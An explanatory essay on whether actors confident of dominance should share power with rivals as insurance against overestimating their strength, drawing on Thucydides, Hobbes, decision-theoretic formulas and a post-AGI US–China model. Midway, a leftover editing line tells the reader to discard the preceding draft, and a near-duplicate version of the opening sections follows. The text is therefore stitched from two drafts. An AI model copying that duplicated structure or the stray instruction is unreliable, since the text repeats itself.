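# Inclusive settlements as insurance against overestimating one's own power

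## What is the insurance argument for sharing power with rivals?

An actor such as a state, a ruling party or a company may believe it is strong enough to dictate terms to its rivals. It can then exclude them, leaving them with little or nothing, or agree to an inclusive settlement, which guarantees them a share of resources, power or protection even though the actor thinks it could refuse. The insurance argument supports the inclusive settlement solely on the grounds of the actor's own interest. The actor may have overestimated its strength. If it has, it will be much better off for having shared, and if it hasn't, it will have given up little. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they don't expect a fire.

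### The Spartan offer of 425 BC

An early version of the argument comes from the Peloponnesian War, which Athens and Sparta fought for the leadership of Greece. In the spring of 425 BC an Athenian general fortified Pylos, in Spartan territory, and the Spartans put more than 400 soldiers on the island of Sphacteria to block the harbour. *Revisiting the Pylos Episode and Thucydides' 'Bias' Against Cleon* (Nikolaidis, 2021) recounts how the Athenian fleet then won a battle in the bay and cut the soldiers off. Sparta handed over about sixty warships to secure an armistice and sent envoys to Athens. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* gives their speech at length.

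The Spartan envoys warned that people who succeed unexpectedly tend to grasp at more, while those who have seen fortune change most often trust it least. They cited Sparta as evidence. No power in Greece had stood higher, and Spartans had thought themselves better placed to grant such requests than to make them. Sparta's resources had not changed, and the envoys blamed its setback on "an error of judgment, to which all are equally liable". They argued that Athens should therefore not count on its luck. War does not stop where a combatant would like it to, so sensible people make peace while they are ahead. If Athens refused and later failed, everyone would attribute even its present success to luck.

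The envoys named their terms only after this. They offered peace, alliance and friendship in return for the men on the island. Waiting was risky for both sides, since the men might break out or the blockade might force them to give in. The envoys argued that a generous peace would last, because an enemy who swears to harsh terms under compulsion looks for revenge, whereas one who receives better terms than he expected owes "a debt of generosity" and feels bound in honour to keep his word. They urged the two cities to settle "while the issue is still in doubt", before some irreparable loss made the hatred permanent. They added that the other Greeks would thank Athens for the peace, and that the rest of Greece would defer to Athens and Sparta if the two were united.

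The envoys were pleading from the losing side and used every argument they had. The insurance argument is the first part of their plea, the appeal to Sparta's own misjudgment. The inclusion they proposed was narrow, since two great powers would share first place in Greece and everyone else would rank below them.

The Athenians believed they could have the treaty whenever they wanted. Cleon, an influential popular leader, persuaded the assembly to demand that the men first surrender and that Sparta then return four places Athens had given up in an earlier agreement. The envoys asked to discuss the details privately with commissioners, because offering concessions in public would discredit Sparta with its allies if Athens then rejected them. Cleon denounced the request as proof of bad faith, and the talks collapsed.

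The blockade went badly at first, and the Athenians regretted their refusal. But in early August, about two months after the embassy, they captured almost 300 of the men. Thucydides writes that after later defeats at Delium and Amphipolis, the Athenians lost the confidence in their strength that had made them refuse, and regretted the missed opportunity. The war ended in 404 BC when Athens, starving, surrendered, as the ancient-history site Livius describes in *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*.

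This does not settle whether Athens was wrong to refuse at the time, because twenty-one years and many other decisions, including the invasion of Sicily, came between the embassy and the surrender. Nikolaidis reports that most scholars think Thucydides favoured accepting the offer, but suspects that Thucydides found the envoys' arguments weak. Nikolaidis also points out that the later passage about regret describes the mood of 421 BC. The speech is valuable mainly because it states the reasoning clearly.

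### The premises

An actor's advantage is real if the actor could impose its terms, and illusory if the advantage would fail once rivals challenged it.

1. The actor's advantage may be illusory, however real it looks from the inside.
2. If the advantage is illusory, exclusion is catastrophic, because the actor ends up at the mercy of rivals to whom it left little or nothing.
3. If the advantage is illusory, an inclusive settlement softens the fall, because the actor itself then holds one of the guaranteed shares.
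4. If the advantage is real, an inclusive settlement costs the actor little.
5. So the actor should include its rivals.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The advantage is real | The advantage is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor excludes its rivals** | It takes everything, or nearly everything | It loses, and the winners owe it nothing |
| **The actor includes its rivals** | It gives up a share and keeps most of the value | It loses its lead but keeps a protected share, if the settlement holds |

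An actor does better by excluding rivals if its advantage is real and by including them if it is illusory, so the argument depends on how much better it does in each case. The premium (s) is the fraction of the total value that the actor gives up by including others when its advantage is real. The payout is how much better off the actor is for having included them when the advantage proves illusory. At Pylos, the premium was whatever Athens could have extracted by holding on to its position, and Cleon's list of four places is a fair guide to his estimate of it.

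The conclusion also depends on the actor's confidence (p), the probability it gives to its advantage being real. "Little" and "catastrophic" describe only amounts, and the conclusion follows only once the actor has weighted them by probability. Exclusion has the higher expected value (the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability) when p is above a break-even level, and inclusion does when p is below it. A sufficiently confident actor could therefore accept the first four premises and still reasonably reject the fifth line.

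The table also leaves out any effect of the actor's choice on the strength of its advantage. Generous terms might encourage a challenge, which was the Athenians' reason, nine years after Pylos, for refusing to leave the island of Melos neutral.

### How secure the premises are

The first premise requires only that error be possible, which is hard to deny. Some evidence suggests that error is more likely than decision-makers think. In the study *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. They were also more prone to believe false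 statements than to doubt true ones.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence, rather than considered judgments about whether one's own side would win a fight. The same study cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who, if anything, were underconfident, so careful staff work may remove much of the bias. But leaders don't always do that work. The study's example is the invasion of Iraq, which senior members of the George W. Bush administration chose on the intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards. The planners mistook the force's ability to topple a government for a broader kind of strength.

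How catastrophic a loss is, in the sense of the second premise, depends partly on what the actor wants. A risk-averse actor prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each further unit is worth less to it than the one before. A farmer who sells his wheat at a fixed price before the harvest behaves this way. Such an actor would lose far more value by losing nearly everything than it would gain by winning everything. An actor with linear values values each further unit equally, so it will find a gamble for the whole prize much more tempting.

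The third premise looks to me like the most fragile if we take the insurance comparison literally. A homeowner buys a policy from a company that courts can force to pay. Here the rivals are the insurers, and they must keep their promise just when they have discovered that they are the stronger side. It is hard to make a deal hold when one party will later be strong enough to break it, a difficulty called the commitment problem. The envoys' answer was gratitude and honour, which are a weak guarantee of a city's safety.

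The draft above slips into the first person and breaks off, so please discard it and use this complete version.

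## What is the insurance argument for sharing power with rivals?

An actor such as a state, a ruling party or a company may believe it is strong enough to dictate terms to its rivals. It can then exclude them, leaving them with little or nothing, or it can agree to an inclusive settlement, which guarantees them a share of resources, power or protection even though the actor thinks it could refuse. The insurance argument supports the inclusive settlement solely on the basis of the actor's own interest. The actor will be much better off for having shared if it has overestimated its strength, and it gives up little by sharing if it hasn't. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they don't expect a fire.

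### The Spartan offer of 425 BC

An early version of the argument comes from the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta. In the spring of 425 BC an Athenian general fortified Pylos, in the Peloponnese, and the Spartans put more than 400 soldiers on the nearby island of Sphacteria to block the harbour. The Athenian fleet then won a battle in the bay and cut the soldiers off (Nikolaidis 2021, *Revisiting the Pylos Episode and Thucydides' 'Bias' Against Cleon*). Sparta handed over about sixty warships to secure an armistice and sent envoys to Athens. Thucydides gives their speech at length in *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

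The envoys warned that people who succeed unexpectedly tend to grasp at more, while those who have seen fortune change most often trust it least. They used Sparta as their example. No power in Greece had stood higher, and Spartans had thought themselves better placed to grant such requests than to make them. Sparta's resources were unchanged, but it had made "an error of judgment, to which all are equally liable". Athens, they argued, should therefore not count on its luck. War does not stop where a combatant would like it to, so sensible people make peace while they are ahead. If Athens refused and later failed, everyone would attribute even its present success to luck.

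The envoys named their terms only after this, offering peace, alliance and friendship in return for the men on the island. They said that waiting was risky for both sides, since the men might break out or the blockade might force them to surrender. They also argued that a generous peace would last. An enemy forced to swear to harsh terms looks for revenge, whereas one who receives better terms than he expected owes, in the words Thucydides gives them, "a debt of generosity", and honour inclines him to keep his agreement. Finally, they urged the two cities to settle while the outcome was still in doubt, before some irreparable loss made the hatred permanent. They said that the other Greeks would thank Athens for the peace, and that if Athens and Sparta were united, the rest of Greece would defer to both cities.

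The envoys were pleading for the losing side and used every argument they had. The insurance argument is the first part of their plea, where they appeal to Sparta's own misjudgment. The inclusion they offered was also narrow, because two great powers would share first place in Greece and everyone else would rank below them.

The Athenians believed they could have the treaty whenever they chose. Cleon, an influential popular leader, persuaded them to demand that the men first surrender and that Sparta then return four places Athens had given up in an earlier agreement. According to Thucydides, the envoys asked to discuss terms with commissioners, because offering concessions in public would discredit Sparta with its allies if Athens then refused. Cleon denounced the request as proof of bad faith, and the talks collapsed.

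For some time it was unclear who had been right. The blockade went badly, and the Athenians regretted their refusal. Then, in early August, about two months after the embassy, they captured almost 300 of the men. Athens was later defeated at Delium and Amphipolis, and Thucydides writes that it then no longer had the confidence in its strength that had made it refuse. A starving Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC, ending the war, as Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* describes.

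This doesn't settle whether Athens was wrong to refuse at the time. Athens surrendered twenty-one years after the embassy, following many other decisions, including the invasion of Sicily. Nikolaidis reports that most scholars think Thucydides favoured accepting the offer, but he suspects that Thucydides found the envoys' arguments weak. He also points out that the passage about Athenian regret describes the mood of 421 BC.

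### The premises

An actor's advantage is real if the actor could impose its terms even when rivals challenged it, and illusory otherwise.

1. The actor's advantage may be illusory, however real it looks from the inside.
2. If the advantage is illusory, exclusion is catastrophic, because the actor ends up at the mercy of rivals to whom it left little or nothing.
3. If the advantage is illusory, an inclusive settlement softens the fall, because the actor itself then holds one of the guaranteed shares.
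4. If the advantage is real, an inclusive settlement costs the actor little.
5. So the actor should include its rivals.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The advantage is real | The advantage is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| The actor excludes its rivals | It takes everything, or nearly everything | It loses, and the winners owe it nothing |
| The actor includes its rivals | It gives up a share and keeps most of the value | It loses its lead but keeps a protected share, if the settlement holds |

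An actor does better by excluding rivals if its advantage is real and by including them if the advantage is illusory, so the argument depends on how large those two differences are. The premium (s) is the fraction of the total value that the actor gives up by including rivals when its advantage is real. The payout is how much better off the actor is for having included them when the advantage is illusory. At Pylos, the premium was whatever Athens could have extracted by holding out, and the four places Cleon demanded are a fair guide to what he thought that was.

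The conclusion also depends on the actor's confidence (p), which is the probability it gives to its advantage being real. The actor must weight the amounts described as "little" and "catastrophic" by that probability before the conclusion can follow. Exclusion has the higher expected value (the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability) when p is above a certain level, called the break-even confidence, and inclusion does when p is below it. A sufficiently confident actor could therefore accept all four premises and still reasonably reject the conclusion.

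In the table, the actor's choice also has no effect on the strength of its advantage, but in reality it may. Generous terms might encourage a challenge. The Athenians gave this reason for refusing to leave the island of Melos neutral, nine years after Pylos.

### How secure the premises are

The first premise requires only that error is possible, which is hard to deny. Some evidence suggests that error is more likely than decision-makers think. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a study in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements about international affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

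These were quick answers to surveys, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence. Judging whether one's own side would win a fight usually takes more thought. The study also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident, so careful staff work may remove much of the bias. But leaders don't always do that work. The study's example is the invasion of Iraq. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration chose to invade on the intuitive assumption that American forces, which were strong enough to topple the government, could also easily stabilise the country afterwards.

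How catastrophic a loss would be, in the sense of the second premise, depends partly on what the actor wants. A risk-averse actor prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, because each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. A farmer who sells his wheat at a fixed price before the harvest does this. An actor with linear values regards twice the resources as twice as good, however much it already has, so it will find a gamble for the whole prize much more tempting.

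The third premise is probably the most fragile. Courts can force an insurance company to pay a homeowner, but here the insurers are the rivals, who must honour the deal just when they have discovered that they are the stronger side. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: the difficulty of making a deal hold when a party will later be strong enough to break it. The envoys relied on gratitude and honour, which are weak assurances when a city is at stake.

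Like insurance, a power-sharing agreement has to be arranged before the outcome is known. The research group Forethought makes this point in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which considers whether the United States and China should agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Once one power has such a lead, it has little reason to bargain. Forethought's main example is easier than the Athenian case, though, because both powers in it put their chances at even and each insures the other, whereas the Athenians thought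 they had already won.

### What the argument is not

People who favour sharing power often do so because they think it just. That reason holds even when an actor's advantage is beyond doubt, while the insurance argument applies only if the actor could be wrong. But it can also persuade an actor that cares nothing for its rivals. Fairness and insurance are closest in the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such people would choose the rules that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, and the philosopher John Rawls argued that they would give priority to whoever is in the worst position. But Forethought observes that the parties to actual deals face only a partial veil. An actor that is 95 percent sure of winning has little doubt about its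 future position, so the terms it would accept as insurance may be far from fair.

Sharing power can also benefit rivals by increasing the total they have to share. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for everything. Peace avoids the losses of fighting, and parties who want different things can each get more of what they care about. The envoys' promise of joint leadership in Greece offered a gain of this kind. This reason for sharing overlaps a little with insurance, which is itself a kind of trade in which a party gives up something if it wins in order to have more if it loses. But the numbered argument holds even if sharing doesn't increase the total. For example, Athens could have had reason to settle even if the Spartan alliance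 had been worthless to it.

The insurance argument is for a side that concludes from the evidence that it is winning. One can accept that conclusion as the best estimate and still ask what happens if it is wrong. An actor that knows its rivals are strong, by contrast, concedes out of necessity. Sparta offered Athens good terms in 425 BC because the Athenians had surrounded Spartan soldiers.

### Hobbes's ninth law of nature

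The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes knew the envoys' speech well because he had translated Thucydides. Liberty Fund's *Hobbes Translation of Thucydides* (2023) dates his version to 1629, more than twenty years before he published *Leviathan*. Chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, lists rules of reason for people who want to escape a state of war. The ninth is that everyone should acknowledge everyone else as an equal by nature, and Hobbes calls breaking this rule pride.

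Hobbes argues that people should follow this rule and grant each other equal terms whether or not nature made them equal, because people who think themselves equal "will not enter into conditions of peace, but upon equal terms". Under his tenth law, which follows from this one, nobody making peace should reserve a right that he would not allow to everyone else. Hobbes gives the Greek name for breaking it, *pleonexia*, the desire for more than one's share. Thucydides makes much the same complaint about the Athenians after Pylos.

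Hobbes recommends the same conduct as the envoys did, but his ninth law concerns how rivals estimate themselves, whereas the insurance argument concerns how the actor estimates itself. Even an actor that is right about its superiority will have to fight a rival who refuses to believe it. Hobbes therefore gives an actor with a real advantage a reason to prefer inclusion, since exclusion may lead to war, but he does not show that the actor might lose.

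Elsewhere in the chapter Hobbes comes closer to the insurance argument. He remarks that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom. He also answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements when doing so would bring enough power to ignore everyone else. Hobbes replies that in a state of war nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit without allies, and that an unforeseeable lucky result does not make a reckless act wise. He gives much less support to the third premise. He holds that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either side fears the other will not perform, and that only a power able to compel both sides can remove that fear.

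## How sure must an actor be before exclusion pays?

The conclusion of the insurance argument depends on how much each of four outcomes is worth to the actor. Let full control be worth 1, and let ending up with nothing but suffering no further harm be worth 0. Exclusion yields 1 if the actor's advantage is real and d if it is illusory. Inclusion yields 1 − s if the advantage is real, where s is the premium, and g if it is illusory. The payout is therefore g − d.

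An actor with confidence p can expect:

- p + (1 − p)d from exclusion
- p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g from inclusion

Inclusion has the higher expected value when

(1 − p)(g − d) > p × s

The left side is the payout multiplied by the chance that the actor will need it. The right side is the premium multiplied by the chance that the actor will have paid it for nothing. The two sides are equal at the break-even confidence:

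p = (g − d) / ((g − d) + s)

In terms of odds, an actor should exclude its rivals only if the odds that its advantage is real exceed the ratio of the payout to the premium. If the payout is five times the premium, those odds must be better than 5 to 1.

| Value if weak but included (g) | Value if weak and excluding (d) | Premium (s) | Payout ÷ premium | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
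| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 50 | 98% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.1 | 15 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |

In the first row, a strong actor that settles gives up a tenth of the total (the premium), and a weak one gets half. An actor that is 80 percent sure of its strength should include its rivals, but one that is 90 percent sure should not. In the second row, the premium is only a hundredth, so an actor that is 90 percent sure should include them too, because it can expect 0.94 of the total from inclusion and 0.90 from exclusion.

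The third row returns to the larger premium but sets d at −1, which puts defeat as far below having nothing as full control is above it. A ruler who expects to be executed after losing power is in roughly this position. In the last row, the settlement gives a weak actor little protection, and inclusion is the better choice only if the actor thinks it is more likely to be weak than strong.

These values are only illustrations. What a share really costs, and whether rivals would honour it, varies a great deal from case to case.

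### When a concession is only a fair bet

Many settlements fix one share for good, so the actor gets the same fraction of the seats, territory or revenue however strong it turns out to be. In that case g = 1 − s. If the actor also has linear values and gets nothing when it excludes its rivals and loses (d = 0), the payout and the premium add up to 1, and the break-even confidence is 1 − s.

This limits the argument a good deal. If an actor is 90 percent confident that exclusion would succeed, and inclusion means permanently giving up 10 percent, then inclusion brings it 0.9 for certain and exclusion brings it 0.9 on average. With linear values, it has no reason to prefer either. The same is true whenever the share it would concede equals its doubt.

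The actor would do better if it could concede less than its chance of losing, 1 − p. But rivals who agree about the odds can expect 1 − p from contesting everything, and if they also have linear values, they will refuse anything less. Tomasik treats this expected value as the minimum any party will accept. If winning is worth 100 to a party, a compromise must offer it at least 100 times its probability of winning. When both sides want the same thing, their minimums add up to the whole, so neither can gain from compromise. In his example, one agent wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, wants only staples. Both are indifferent between a sure split of two-thirds to one-third and a fight for everything at the same odds.

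This limit also applies to the first row of the table. At 70 percent confidence, those terms raise the actor's expected value from 0.70 to 0.78 and lower its rivals' from 0.30 to 0.22. The rivals might accept the terms if they thought they were weaker than the actor privately feared, but the actor can't count on that.

It is probably more common for both sides to be too optimistic. If each is 70 percent sure of winning, each will demand at least 0.7, and no division can satisfy both. An experiment in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* suggests how this could happen. Half of the officials estimated the chance that, for example, Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions the total averaged 110 percent, because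 people tended to believe whichever version they saw. Two governments that each ask "will we win?" may make the same mistake.

### Gains beyond a fair bet

A settlement can benefit both sides if it saves them the damage of a conflict. Suppose excluding rivals requires a fight that destroys a tenth of the total. An actor who is 90 percent confident of winning can then expect 0.81 of the total from fighting, and its rivals can expect 0.09. If they settle, they can divide the remaining tenth. In Tomasik's example, two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could instead take 50 each and avoid the injuries.

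If the fight destroys a fraction c of what is at stake, the break-even confidence for giving up a fixed share s rises from 1 − s to (1 − s)/(1 − c). Once c is as large as s, even an actor that is certain of its strength does at least as well by sharing. Such an actor would be sharing for the sake of peace, as Hobbes advised, rather than as insurance against overestimating its power.

Risk aversion creates a gain even if a fight would destroy nothing, because a risk-averse actor will pay something for certainty alone.

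The two sides can also gain if they want different things. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from fighting.

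But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to eliminate 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 points for certain, because each gives up 40 points of its own value in a concession that gives the other side 60.

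The stronger side also gains when the contest is uneven, but it gains less. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80, and the welfarists get about 34 instead of 20. The ecologists' premium is therefore about 12 percent, while their chance of losing is 20 percent. With the same assumptions, a side with a 95 percent chance of winning would get about 98 and its rival about 15. A confident actor can therefore gain only a little from this kind of bargain, and nothing if the two sides' aims are exact opposites.

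Rivals may also want resources in different circumstances. Forethought describes two people, Ava and Ben, who each hold 50 units and have no aversion to risk. There is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit would be worth 100 times as much to Ava. Ben values units the same either way. He agrees to give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's rises from 545 to about 1,040. A ruling party could be in Ava's position if it cares more about legal protection in opposition than about a few extra seats in government.

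### Errors in the estimate of confidence

The formula takes p as given, but an actor has to work p out, and its method may be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for very unlikely catastrophes, such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle accelerator. They point out that a report which puts the risk at one in a billion gives only the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to add together two cases:

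P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is flawed. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues note that the same correction pulls very high estimates down. Suppose an actor's analysts conclude that its advantage is real with probability 99.9 percent. Their method is sound with probability 90 percent, and otherwise their conclusion is no better than a coin toss. The actor's confidence should be

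0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949

or about 95 percent. With a premium of 0.01 and a break-even confidence of 98 percent, this reverses the choice. The actor would have excluded its rivals at 99.9 percent and should include them at 95 percent. With a premium of 0.1 it should still exclude them, because 95 percent is well above 83 percent.

More precise analysis by the same method would not help. Even if the analysts reported complete certainty, a 10 percent chance of an unsound method would limit the actor's confidence to 95 percent. To get past 98 percent, the actor would have to be more than about 96 percent confident in the method. Replacing the coin-toss assumption with a more favorable one may still not be enough. If the advantage were 80 percent likely to be real even when the method failed, the corrected figure would be 97.9 percent, just below the break-even level.

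It is hard to say how often such methods fail. Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, of the model that applies the theory to a case, and of calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but omitted one of the reacting materials, lithium-7, from their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. An assessment of military strength can fail in a similar way if it omits a neutral power that later joins the other side.

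In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, officials making unaided judgments were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they gave a statement a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. So although 90 percent may be a fair figure for a careful staff assessment, it would be optimistic for a leader's intuition.

An actor can reduce this kind of doubt by getting a second opinion. Suppose another assessment, also 90 percent likely to be sound, reaches the same result by an independent route. The chance that both are unsound is 1 percent, and the actor's confidence rises to about 99.4 percent. Exclusion is then the better choice again, even with the 0.01 premium. But the two assessments must be independent, and they won't be if both teams rely on the same spies or want to please the same leader. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the danger objectively and another argue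 that it is real, with each criticising the other's work.

### Why those who act tend to have overestimated

Of the actors that consider trying to take everything, the ones that try are those that concluded they were strong enough, and some of them were wrong. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate usually wins. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays.

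Bostrom and colleagues show that something similar happens when any member of a group can act alone. In one of their examples, an initiative has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of the errors' typical size) of 1. A single member would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, but in a group of four, the chance that at least one would is about 50 percent.

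Bidders in an auction all estimate the value of the same item, whereas rivals for power each estimate their own strength. But the rivals that believe they are dominant will still include many that have overestimated themselves, especially if real dominance is rare. Suppose that 100 factions consider seizing sole power, that only 10 are strong enough, and that each judges its own strength correctly 90 percent of the time. Nine of the strong factions will conclude that they are strong enough, but so will nine of the 90 weak ones, so only half of the factions that reach this conclusion will be right.

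A single actor can make the same mistake when it compares its own options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take their estimates at face value and choose the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Similarly, a general who picks the most promising of three plans of attack should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

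Evolution may have made people overconfident. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models individuals who must decide whether to claim a resource without knowing exactly how strong their opponents are. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, both suffer a loss from the conflict and the stronger one wins the resource. In one version of the model, overconfident individuals take over the population whenever the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times that loss. Greater uncertainty about opponents favours a larger bias, so Johnson and Fowler expect people to be most overconfident in unfamiliar strategic situations.

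Their model also provides an argument for exclusion, because in it overconfident individuals gain by claiming resources that stronger but more cautious rivals don't contest. An illusory advantage does no harm if nobody tests it, so p in the payoff formula should include the chance that the actor is weak but its rivals never find out. If an actor is 80 percent sure that its advantage is real, and thinks there is an even chance that rivals would leave an illusory one untested, exclusion has a 90 percent chance of working. With a premium of 0.1, that is enough to make exclusion the better choice.

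This argument works only when losing does modest harm. In the same version of the model, underconfident individuals take over when conflict does much more harm than the resource is worth, and the insurance argument is mainly about that situation. Individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model also cannot share the resource, so the model can't show whether overconfident claimants would do better than those who settle.

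### Does a well-calibrated actor need the argument?

Someone might object that all these corrections belong in p. A well-calibrated actor, whose 90 percent judgments come true 90 percent of the time, has already allowed for unsound methods and for selection. It can therefore compare the expected values and needs no separate argument about insurance.

The objection is right that nobody should count the same doubt twice. An actor that has lowered its confidence from 99.9 to 95 percent because its method might be unsound should not lower it further for the same reason. There are also established ways to make the corrections. Rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by "bid shading", in which they bid what the item would be worth if their estimate turned out to be the highest. A blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that, for errors like those in their illustration, Smith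 and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical of similar cases.

Calibration makes an actor's confidence accurate, but not necessarily high, and it doesn't change the payoffs. Under the insurance argument, a perfectly calibrated actor with 95 percent confidence should still include its rivals if the premium is 0.01 and the payout is 0.5. People who are 95 percent sure of something often plan as if they were certain and ignore the payoffs in the other 5 percent of cases.

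Few actors are well calibrated. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full Bayesian correction, because they have limited computing power and the values at stake are usually hard to express as numbers. States also get little feedback, since none can test many judgments about whether it can dominate its rivals.

Training helps somewhat. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, some of the officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before taking the survey. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability estimates, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). But answering "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.250, better than either group.

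### How much can a sliver of doubt justify?

No actor can be completely certain of its strength, so the insurance argument might seem to justify any concession. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. A rival could use this reasoning to demand half of everything from an actor that is 99 percent sure it could refuse.

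The break-even formula blocks this demand as long as the payout is limited. Rearranging it gives the largest premium worth paying, which is (g − d)(1 − p)/p:

| Doubt (1 − p) | Largest premium if the payout is 0.5 | Largest premium if the payout is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

A small doubt justifies only a small concession. To justify giving up half of one's power at 1 percent doubt, a settlement would have to prevent a loss about 50 times as large as the value of full control. Few actors face a loss that large in a contest for power, although a government that fears the extermination of its people may think it does.

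If an actor accepts such large stakes, it faces the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a large sacrifice by threatening an enormous but very improbable harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that this objection doesn't apply when the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The same reply works for many actors considering exclusion, because a doubt of 5 or 20 percent is an ordinary risk, and people insure against much smaller ones.

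A tiny doubt about its own power justifies inclusion only if an actor has some specific reason to think that exclusion is more likely to end in ruin, such as a group of excluded rivals who could plausibly unite against it. Concessions can be disastrous too, since a rival might use its guaranteed share to rearm and later destroy the actor that granted it. Ord and colleagues reason similarly in reply to critics who worried that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so the world seems just as likely to end because someone *didn't* drop it, and the two risks cancel out.

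## How much depends on the actor's attitude to risk?

The payoffs in the break-even formula measure how much the actor values each outcome, and few actors value resources in proportion to their quantity. A ruler who controls one country may care much more about keeping it than about acquiring a second. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it makes an actor risk-averse. A settlement that would only break even for an actor with linear values can therefore be good insurance for a risk-averse one.

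The certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount an actor would accept in exchange for it, measures the size of this effect. In an example from Forethought, two parties each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25, and whenever one gets 100 the other gets 25. Each values resources at the square root of their quantity, so the gamble has an average value of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. A sure 56.25 units would be worth the same, although the gamble yields 62.5 units on average. If the parties agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain, so both gain even though the total stays the same.

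### Two great powers and 10,000 units

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China in its main model, where the stakes are much higher. Each power holds 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. They agree on the probability p that the United States will win. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

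With logarithms to base 10, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. The race therefore has an expected utility of 4p for the United States, and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units. At even odds, this is 100 units, so the United States would prefer any deal that gave it more than that. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

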